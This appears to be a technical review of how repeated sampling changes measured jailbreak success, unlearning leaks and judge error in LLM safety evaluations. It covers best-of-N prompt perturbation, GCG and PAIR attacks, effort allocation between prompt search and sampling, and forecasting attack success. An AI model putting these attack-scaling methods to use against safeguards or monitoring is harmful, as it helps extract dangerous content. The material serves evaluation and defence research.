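The score also depends on how many samples the test draws. At T = 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, every possible text has some probability, so any model would eventually fail on every request if sampled without limit. Models differ in how many samples this takes, and a score at one sample count doesn't show how the result would change with more or fewer samples.

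About 82% of the requests drew no harmful output from Olmo-3-7B in 10,000 samples each. If the judge missed nothing, then by the bound from the first section, the probability of a harmful output is below about 0.03% for each of these requests, at 95% confidence.

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. Under repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

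Which of two models looks safer can depend on the number of samples, as an invented example shows. Suppose model A has a harm probability of 1% on a tenth of requests and zero on the rest, while model B has a harm probability of 0.03% on half of requests and zero on the rest. After 100 samples per request, A has failed on about 6% of requests and B on about 1.5%. After 10,000 samples, A has failed on 10% and B on about 48%. A's average harm probability is 0.1%, nearly seven times B's 0.015%. A is therefore worse for the public as a whole, but a very persistent attacker can get harmful responses to more requests from B.

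### The user who asks once

Hardly anyone sends the same request 10,000 times. For a person who sends it once, the relevant measure is the probability of a harmful answer at the product's own settings. A request that produces one harmful answer in 10,000 is close to safe by that measure.

Angell and colleagues reply that developers have to consider all their users together. In their example from the first section, a failure that no single user is likely to see still happens about once a day. They also point out that people send language models billions of queries a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen thousands of times a day.

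Even a low rate of harmful answers can produce many harmful outputs at this scale. On prompts answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues measured harmful shares of up to 1.40% at T = 2. At that rate, a million such answers would include 14,000 harmful ones.

The argument from scale also depends on how often people send risky requests. Suppose one query in a thousand resembles a StrongREJECT request and the rest carry no risk. A million queries a day would then include 1,000 risky ones. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model would give one about once every three years. At one in a thousand, it would give one about once a day. A benchmark of harmful requests can't be used to measure how common such requests are in real traffic, and Angell and colleagues list estimating failure rates on realistic user prompts as future work.

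The same team also found that ordinary paraphrases can shift the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. The rate for one wording is therefore a weak guide to how a model handles the same question when many people ask it in their own words.

The objection is weakest when the user is a deliberate attacker, who can easily resend a request and may need only one good answer. The right measure is then the risk over k attempts, with k set by the attacker's resources and the provider's limits.

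### Knowledge that returns under sampling

Repeated sampling has also changed how researchers assess unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model, such as private data or hazardous knowledge. The standard test here also used one greedy answer per question.

Scholten and colleagues challenged that practice in 2024. They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books. When they sampled answers instead, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. Too few samples can produce a high upper bound, but with about a thousand samples at 95% confidence, a bound above 10% requires more than 80 leaks.

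They also drew 1,024 answers to a single question from TOFU, a benchmark built on the biographies of invented authors. Pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores produced very different spreads of answers. But for two methods, the average score over the samples matched the greedy score, so greedy decoding measured the typical leak correctly and missed only the variation around it.

The same paper applied the approach to harmful requests, with 1,024 samples from each of three older models. In the example requests it plots, the samples were on average much more toxic than the greedy answer. These few examples cannot establish a general gap, and benchmark averages barely changed in the larger temperature experiments.

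*Leak@k* extended the idea to several benchmarks and many unlearning methods. Its measure is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. To estimate it, the researchers draw 200 answers per question and, in effect, average over every possible group of k. When each answer either leaks or does not, and c of n answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of 200 answers leak, for example, a group of 128 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. This method gives steadier results than drawing k answers once, because it uses all 200.

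The next table shows some TOFU results for a small Llama model at T = 1 with no top-p cut-off. A score of 1 would mean that the most revealing answer always contained the correct information. NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods, and RULE-GradDiff is the paper's own.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
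| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The paper concludes that unlearned models still hold the information, but the retrained model's score makes that less certain. The retrained model never saw the biographies, yet its score rises to 0.622, presumably because some answers are easy to guess in 128 tries. In another of the paper's tests, a model retrained without a news article was asked for the new number of a Polish bus route. The question mentioned the old number, 666, and the model produced the correct new one, 669, within 64 samples.

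A fairer measure of retained knowledge is how far a model's score exceeds the retrained model's. For NPO, that excess is 0.037 at one sample and 0.123 at 128, so repeated sampling reveals some retained knowledge that a single answer mostly misses, but much less than the rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model at every sample count, so these scores are no evidence that it retains the biographies.

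The ranking of methods also depends on the number of samples here. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO at one sample but more at 128. RULE-GradDiff keeps leaks rare at every sample count. During training, it samples from the model, finds the answers that leak and trains against those too.

Top-p affected leaks more than temperature did. The TOFU scores stayed nearly constant as k grew at T = 1 with top-p at 0.2, but rose clearly at T = 0.2 with no top-p cut-off. A low top-p can therefore make unlearning look successful even in a test with many samples.

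### When a jailbreak must work every time

An unreliable attack can look powerful if one success in many attempts is enough to count it as successful. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chipmaker Qualcomm, raise this concern and report jailbreak prompts that worked in only five of ten attempts despite a published attack success rate of 80%. Their CAS-eval method counts a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" all k times.

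The paper tested four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge compared, though the paper's summary gives a maximum drop of 30 points. The ASR of PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps revising the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%.

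The fall in ASR seems to come from the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the ASR was the same at k = 10 as at k = 1, and they attribute the whole decline to random variation in the judge's verdicts. The flat result suggests that the judge assessed the same answer to each prompt ten times, because if the attacked model had written a new answer for each verdict, some jailbreaks should have failed on later tries even with a perfectly consistent judge. The experiment is also small. The researchers mention a set of ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the ASR by ten percentage points.

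The 30% repeat rate in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* is better evidence that successful jailbreaks often fail on a second try.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe the attack success rate (ASR) at k = 1 as biased upward. This is true if the goal is to measure reliable success, but requiring ten successes out of ten does not correct an estimate of how often an attack works, because it measures a different quantity. For one prompt with harm probability p, the score is p for a single attempt, 1 − (1 − p)^10 for at least one success in ten attempts, and p^10 for ten successes out of ten.

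| Measure | p = 0.03 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 3% | 50% | 90% | How often does a person who asks once get a harmful answer? |
| Any of ten | 26% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | Can someone who keeps trying get a harmful answer? |
| All of ten | about 0% | 0.1% | 35% | Can someone rely on this prompt every time? |

The last question matters to an attacker who builds an automated service on a jailbreak and cannot check each answer, but much less to someone who wants one set of instructions and can recognise a good answer. A developer who reported only the strictest measure would record a prompt that works half the time as almost harmless.

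### How judge errors accumulate

Tests that take thousands of samples per request need a judge with a very low false-alarm rate, because each sample is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge independently flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, a model that never produces anything harmful will have at least one output wrongly flagged on about 63% of requests after 1,000 samples (1 − 0.999^1000), and on nearly all of them after 10,000.

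False alarms also swamp real but rare failures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the chance that a judge flags an output as

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p),

where TPR is the share of harmful outputs the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. Take a harm probability of one in 10,000 and a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Over 1,000 samples, the true risk of a harmful output is about 10%, but the measured risk is 66%. Missed harm does less damage to this kind of test. A judge that misses half of the harmful outputs only doubles the number of samples needed to find one.

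Under CAS-eval's rule, the judge's errors accumulate in the other direction. If a judge independently misses 5% of harmful outputs, then for a jailbreak that works every time, it will label all ten outputs harmful only about 60% of the time.

This problem could affect the 10,000-sample table. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 7,400 of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, spread evenly over the requests, those errors alone would produce the full 74.0%. The judge can't be making evenly spread errors at that rate on every model's outputs, because Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% allows at most one per 50,000 outputs. Errors may be more common on Llama's outputs, or may cluster on particular requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge mistakes could affect their estimates.

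*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to take the possibility seriously. In that study, people checked 6,642 outputs that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or about 22%. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for the harmful and harmless groups.) The outputs came from four models under five attack methods, one of which was sending plain requests repeatedly, so the figure may not hold for Angell and colleagues' data.

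Schwinn and colleagues then gave a balanced selection of these outputs to four other judges, which on average did little better than chance. This result is less alarming than the paper's title implies, because the selection contained only outputs that one judge had already flagged. It left out the many plain refusals that judges classify easily. But flagged outputs determine an "at least one" score.

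Researchers have several ways to limit the damage:

- **Choosing a judge with few false alarms.** Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, picked StrongREJECT partly because its creators designed it for a low false positive rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that rate separately from overall accuracy, because false positives directly inflate the ASR.
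- **Requiring several flagged outputs per request.** If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, one flag means a 22% chance of real harm, while ten flags mean a 92% chance of at least one harmful output. Schwinn and colleagues recommend this approach. It works less well when a judge makes the same mistake repeatedly on one request.
- **Correcting the score.** Schwinn and colleagues also multiply the ASR by the share of flags that people confirm. In one comparison this moved the attack with the most samples from first place to last. The correction suits requests with a single flag, but it is too harsh on requests with many.

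Adding more judges helped less than one might expect. Schwinn and colleagues found that the judges agreed almost unanimously on several kinds of request but were wrong.

Testing the judge in advance is difficult at these sample sizes. If each request is sampled 10,000 times, keeping false successes below 5% of requests would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless output in 200,000. Confirming that rate would take roughly 600,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm. JailbreakBench compared judges on 300 responses.

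Human review after the test takes far less work, because one confirmed harmful answer is enough to show that a model can fail on a request. Across the five models in Angell and colleagues' table, about 880 combinations of model and request had at least one flagged output. Reviewers could check the table's main result by looking for one harmful answer for each combination, without reading most of the 15 million outputs.

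## Attacks that vary the prompt and keep the best of many tries

An attacker who gets a refusal can change the request slightly before trying again. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, November 2024) tested this on 17 models and found that 25 random changes per prompt significantly raised the chances of getting past safety training. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (John Hughes, Sara Price and colleagues, December 2024) extended the idea to 10,000 changes per request and to the leading commercial models of the time.

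### The attack and its success rates

A best-of-n attack makes random surface changes to a request, such as altering capitalisation, while keeping it readable. It collects one output for each version and stops when a judge labels an output harmful or the attack reaches its limit on tries. Failed tries don't influence later ones, and the attack needs no access to the model's probabilities. The same approach works on models that accept pictures or speech, by varying how the request's text looks in an image or how a recording of it sounds.

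Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench at T = 1, with up to 10,000 tries per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio. GPT-4o judged the outputs, and the researchers then read every output it flagged, which removes most of the false alarms common in tests of this size. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
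|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The audio figure for GPT-4o is for its Realtime version. When the researchers sent each plain text request once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none.

After 100 tries per request, the ASR was already 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Successes came later on the Gemini models, where only 22% to 30% of the eventual jailbreaks occurred in the first 100 tries. Requests were jailbroken in a similar order on most models, so some requests seem to be harder to jailbreak whichever model receives them.

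### What changing the prompt adds

These rates reflect both changing the prompt and trying thousands of times. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unchanged request 500 times at T = 1. On the strongest text model from each of the three companies, 500 changed prompts reached ASRs between 24% and 68%. These were 3.5 to 22 times the ASRs from 500 unchanged prompts, which were therefore roughly 3% to 19%. Because the number of tries, the requests and the temperature were the same, the gain must come from the changes to the prompts.

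The gain from varying the prompt is smaller on a less resistant model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, sent 100 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B 100 times each at temperature 1. The model gave at least one harmful output for 52 of the requests when they were unchanged, 69 when they were paraphrased, and 89 when they had random character changes. Repetition alone therefore accounts for more than half of the attack's successes on this model.

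Changing the prompt also makes the attack work at temperature zero. With unchanged requests, 500 tries at T = 0 gained almost nothing over one, as expected when greedy decoding returns nearly the same text each time. With changed requests, Hughes and colleagues found that moving from T = 1 to T = 0 lowered the ASR on text models by 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) to 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each changed prompt produces different token probabilities, so the most probable answer can be a refusal for one version and compliance for the next. A provider could remove the randomness in sampling by fixing its model's temperature at zero, but users could still get varied answers by changing their prompts.

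### Newer models

The models in the original test are now two years old. The version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* published at the NeurIPS conference adds that the attack is similarly effective against reasoning models like OpenAI's o1, but o1 is also from 2024.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tests much more recent models with more sophisticated attacks. The strongest attack, which searches through a branching tree of prompts and adapts to the model's answers, succeeded in 8.52% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.02% on Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% on Fable 5.1. These figures are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a share of requests. A rate of 5% per attempt could mean that the attack succeeds on nearly every request within 100 attempts, or that it only ever succeeds on 5% of requests.

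A safeguard's per-attempt failure rate can be a poor guide to how many requests it fails on after repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues attacked Gemma-2-9B behind two safeguards, one of which let through 0.23% of attempts and the other 4.44%. After 100 attempts per request, the first had failed on 12 of 100 requests and the second on 10.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested whether random search is a good guide to a model's weaknesses. It compared random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with combinations that experts assembled from the same pool. The experts achieved a higher average ASR on every model. But on Grok and Gemini, the two most susceptible models, both approaches ranked the areas of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.93 over ten combinations of model and area. This small sample suggests that random search can find a model's weak areas while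 understating how weak they are.

### Two budgets: prompts and outputs

A tester with 10,000 tries can write 10,000 versions of a request and take one output from each, or write 100 versions and take 100 outputs from each. Call the number of versions N and the number of outputs per version M. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives the success rate for any combination. If p is the harm probability of one particular version of one request, then

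ASR(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over versions of (1 − p)^M]^N }.

The inner average is the chance that all M outputs of a random version are safe. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N versions produce only safe outputs.

Suppose half of the possible versions of a request can never succeed and the other half each have a harm probability of 0.06, so the average is 0.03. The table shows three ways to use 100 outputs.

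| Versions (N) | Outputs per version (M) | Chance of at least one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 10 | 93% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% |

An attacker who uses a single version of the prompt has a 50% chance of choosing one that never works, in which case more outputs cannot help. If the versions are drawn at random from the same pool, taking one output from each is never worse than taking the same total from fewer versions. But using fewer versions may reduce the chance of success only slightly, as in the middle row.

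Biroli estimated how many outputs per version of a prompt are useful by testing open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the model's weights. A check with character changes showed the same pattern. At first, an extra output was worth about as much as an extra version. By the fitted values, returns begin to diminish at around 6 outputs per version for Qwen2.5-3B, 9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 15 for Gemma-2-9B, but at fewer than 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. These numbers depend on the judge, and human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful labels on Qwen2.5-3B.

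The best split between trying new prompts and resampling old ones also depends on how much computing a new prompt takes. A random surface change takes almost none, so a best-of-n attacker has little reason to sample any version twice. Resampling makes more sense when a good prompt takes a lot of computing to find.

### Dividing effort between finding prompts and sampling outputs

Many attacks search for a single effective prompt. GCG, for example, appends a string of characters to the request and uses the model's internal calculations to improve that string over hundreds of steps. The standard test then generates one greedy output from the final prompt, which for GCG takes less than 0.01% of the total computation.

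Beyer and colleagues studied sampling-aware attacks, asking whether attackers would do better to spend less effort searching for a prompt and more sampling outputs from it. They ran five existing attacks on four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two of which had extra defences, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step of each search and sampled many outputs from it at T = 0.7. They could then calculate what any split of effort between searching and sampling would have achieved.

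One search step took 35 to 392 times as much computation as sampling one more 256-token answer, depending on the attack. Shifting computation from search to sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points for the same total, or matched the original ASR with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Matching the standard attack with the least computation took 100 to 200 sampled answers, and higher targets needed close to 500, the most the researchers tried. It made little difference whether they took the samples at the end of the search or spread them across it.

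The next table shows GCG's success rates after 250 search steps, with one sampled output and with 50.

| Model | 1 output | 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, with a circuit-breaker defence | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one output, but less safe with 50. The deeper safety training, designed to make a model refuse even after its answer has begun to comply, looks nearly perfect with one output but fails on half of the requests with 50.

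Part of the increase comes from the looser definition of success, since 50 outputs give the model 50 chances to fail. Beyer and colleagues address this by comparing attacks at equal computation. That is the right comparison for an attacker who wants one harmful answer, but it doesn't show that the prompts themselves are any better. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts as the search went on. For the other attacks, the first prompt was often about as good as the last, so if one of them collects an output at every step, its success may come largely from the number of outputs. GCG worked mainly by making refusals less common. When a model did comply, its answers were about as harmful as before.

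### Checking that the attempts differ

These calculations all assume that each attempt is new. Zhang and colleagues store every attempt and use the same formula as *Leak@k* to compute the exact chance that a random subset of N stored attempts contains at least one success. The result is correct for the stored attempts however they were generated, but it predicts what an attacker would achieve only if those attempts differ from one another as an attacker's would.

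The team discovered that one of its own attacks always sent the same text to a model running at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred "attempts" were therefore a single attempt repeated, apart from small rounding differences caused by the way the server batched requests. Nobody could have spotted the mistake by reading the outputs, because each one was a real answer from the model. An audit of the team's 95 stored sets of results found the same problem in several earlier rounds. The team raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

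As a simple check, they now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, taking the median and dividing it by the number of attempts. In their main repeated experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1. A low value can also have a harmless cause, such as a safeguard that answers every blocked request with the same stock sentence. A high value doesn't prove that there was a real search, because rounding differences alone can change the wording of many answers without changing the verdict, as Larsen's results at temperature zero showed.

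### Why published rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing attack success rates based on different numbers of outputs to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Their first example is the early work on decoding settings by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. Huang's attack generated 392 outputs per request, eight at each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model chose the best, while the GCG figure came from one output per request.

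Chouldechova and colleagues then ran the control the original work lacked. They sent the same 100 requests to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and took 49 outputs per request at each of the 49 settings. The average success rate of a single output stayed at about 20% across settings, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful output in 49 rose clearly with temperature.

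The two results are consistent because raising the temperature changed how the failures were distributed across requests. Many requests became less likely to get a harmful answer, while others went from almost no chance of one to a small chance, which is enough to matter over 49 attempts. The original paper's high score therefore came from combining random settings with many attempts, and no single setting was especially dangerous to a person asking once.

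Their second case is a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods in which each method had about 50 attempts per request but the plain requests had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at T = 2.0, and the ASR reached 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original comparison scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Much of the apparent advantage of elaborate jailbreaks could therefore come from the extra attempts.

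The 0.83 calls for caution because the replication used a different judge from the original comparison, and many of the 160 requests are not clearly harmful. One is for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues consider only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Higher temperatures also don't always raise the ASR. When Beyer and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 times each, the ASR peaked at 65% near T = 1 and fell sharply at higher temperatures as the answers became incoherent. The two experiments differ in model, requests and judge, any of which could explain the disagreement.

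Varying the prompt can still help, despite the 0.83. When Hughes and colleagues gave plain and changed requests the same number of tries, the changed ones did much better. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend both the best-of-n attack and plain repetition as baselines that any new jailbreak should beat.

Even with equal attempts, the result depends on how the tester configures the attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks under many configurations with 100 HarmBench requests. For PAIR, they used three instruction templates and one to three rounds of revision. For bijection learning, which teaches the model a code in the prompt and sends the request in that code, they varied the code and the number of teaching examples.

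| Attack and model | Configurations | Best | Mean | Any configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The last column is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. A paper that reported only the best configuration would give 17% for bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B, which is about six times the typical result and well under half of the total exposure. Maple and colleagues want authors to publish all three figures and the rate for each configuration. They also propose measuring how unrepresentative the best result is by dividing the gap between the best and the mean by the best.

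The "any configuration" column has the same weakness as other best-of-many scores, because trying 36 configurations also means making 36 attempts. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between 69% and 88% as evidence that different templates break different requests. But if each run of the best PAIR template had an independent 69% chance of breaking any given request, three runs would break 97% of requests. Testing the best template three times would show how much of the gap comes from the extra attempts. The mean also depends on which configurations are included, since adding ones that never work lowers it without changing the attack.

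To compare two published attack success rates, a reader needs to know how many prompts and outputs the testers used for each request, the decoding settings, the judge, and how the testers combined the results. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. Readers can rarely correct for this unless the testers saved the result of every attempt.

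### How many tries an attacker really gets

The main argument for testing with many attempts is that attackers can make many attempts too. A best-of-n attack needs no expertise and runs automatically, and 100 tries cost little. People who download an open-weight model can try as often as their hardware allows, without anyone noticing.

Users of a hosted model face more obstacles. The provider can limit how many requests an account sends, and each harmful request is another chance for monitoring to catch the attacker. If a provider detected and banned an account with a probability of 1% per harmful request, an attacker would have a 37% chance of completing 100 tries and practically no chance of completing 10,000. At 5% per request, the chance of completing 100 tries would fall below 1%. Attackers can open more accounts, so bans make an attack harder without setting a firm limit on tries. Still,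 an ASR after 10,000 tries describes the model alone better than a product with active monitoring. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

A best-of-n score counts a request as broken if any output is harmful, but to use that output, the attacker must also be able to pick it from the rest. Refusals are easy to skip, and software can do some of the remaining sorting. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, the ASR fell only modestly when a separate scoring model, rather than the judge that decided success, chose one output per request. But that model was trained on the same kind of data as the judge, so the two probably shared many errors.

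Judging whether dangerous technical instructions are correct is much harder, especially for someone who needs a model's help to write them. Zhang and colleagues graded the severity of outputs already labelled harmful in a test of Llama-3.1-8B behind a safeguard. Of 100 requests, 67 had at least one harmful output after 100 attempts, but only 24 had one with specific, practically useful details. An attacker without expert knowledge would have to find those details among many vaguer answers, and some answers that look specific may be wrong.

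## Predicting failure rates for more attempts than were tested

Testers can rarely run thousands of attempts per prompt, so several research groups have tried to predict the results of large tests from small ones. They cannot do this from the average failure rate of a single attempt alone.

Suppose two models each fail on 1% of single attempts. In model A, every prompt has a harm probability of 1%. In model B, 1% of prompts always produce a harmful output and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per prompt, A has failed on 63% of prompts and B still on only 1%. What separates them is how harm probability is spread across prompts, and every forecast in this section depends on an assumption about that spread. In general,

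ASR@k = 1 − average over prompts of (1 − p)^k,

where p is the chance that one attempt on a given prompt succeeds. The average on the right is the unbroken share, meaning the share of prompts that have not yet produced a harmful output. At large k it depends almost entirely on the prompts with the smallest p, because the others have already failed.

### How exponential declines average out to a power law

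For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each added attempt, which is an exponential decline. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 37% for 100 attempts and 0.004% for 1,000. Averaged over a whole benchmark, the chance declines much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on 159 harmful requests and from small models that made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. The chance declined exponentially for each request or problem, but the averages mostly followed a power law, in which making ten times as many attempts always divides the average by the same factor.

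After k attempts, prompts with p well above 1/k have almost certainly failed, and prompts with p well below 1/k almost certainly have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of prompts with p below 1/k. If the share of prompts below any small value x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share is proportional to k^(−b). More exactly, if the density of prompts near p = 0 is C p^(b−1), then for large k

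unbroken share ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b.

In the simplest case, harm probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b = 1. The unbroken share after k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if the density near zero has this form. The exponent b therefore depends on the set of prompts as well as the model. The paper suggests that benchmark designers may help create the pattern by choosing problems that vary widely in difficulty, and that researchers may be more likely to report striking patterns.

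For one model in the jailbreaking data, Llama 3 8B, the share of requests that the attack had not yet broken fell faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the allowed number of tries, so the benchmark contained no nearly immune requests to slow the decline.

### How well the power law predicted larger tests

The researchers behind *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had fitted their results with

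−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of tries per request. When the ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals the unbroken share, so this is the same law in a slightly different form. The success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, imply a b of about 0.28. If that trend continued, the ASR would reach about 88% after 100,000 tries.

To test the law, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and compared its predictions with the observed ASR at 10,000 tries for text, and at 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio.

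The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often. GPT-4o's curve bent slightly, with more successes at large N than a power law predicts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened because of the grading procedure. When human reviewers overruled the flag that had ended an attack, the request counted as unbroken, even though further tries might have succeeded.

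### Fitting the spread of harm probabilities

Fitting a curve to the average across prompts discards how often each prompt failed. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting a distribution to the failure counts for each prompt instead. On synthetic data with a known exponent b, this cut the relative error in b to about a tenth of what the usual line fit gave.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned a similar idea into a forecasting method. They assume that harm probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so it produces a power law with exponent α. A tester makes n attempts on each prompt, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The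 forecast for N attempts is then

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 60% of prompts have been broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the unbroken share should fall from 40% to about 16% after 1,000 attempts, for an ASR of 84%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts for three attacks, two models and two judges. Their comparison method treated each observed failure rate as exact, so a request with no failures in 100 attempts was assumed never to fail. The next table gives four of the 12 results. The ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 attacks use trained models to write the prompts, and "character changes" is the best-of-n attack.

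| Attack and target model | Actual ASR@1000 | Observed rates taken as exact | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Character changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Character changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Across all 12, the average error was 1.7 percentage points for the Beta forecast and 12.0 for the comparison. The method also needs few requests, since fitting it on 80 of the 159 raised the average error only to 2.1 points. It can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given failure rate. In one case it predicted that 95% of requests would fail after 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. In another, it predicted 382 and the true number was 320.

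The Beta forecast was too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two. The largest error was 6 percentage points, for character changes on GPT-4.1-mini with the other judge. Errors in percentage points look small when the ASR is near 100%. For Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini, the forecast was 99.71% and the actual figure was 99.97%, a difference of about a quarter of a point, but the predicted share of unbroken requests was about ten times the actual share.

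These low forecasts, like the earlier ones from the power law, are what a tester would expect if the exponent rises as attempts accumulate.

### A crossover to exponential growth

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan report a larger departure from the power law. With plain requests, they find that the unbroken share follows a power law. When they add attack strings produced by methods such as GCG, the decline can become much steeper:

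unbroken share ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk).

The new quantity, μ, depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts have harm probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law still holds. If the attack gives every prompt a harm probability of at least 1%, μ is about 0.01, and after 1,000 attempts at most about 0.004% of prompts will have produced no harmful response.

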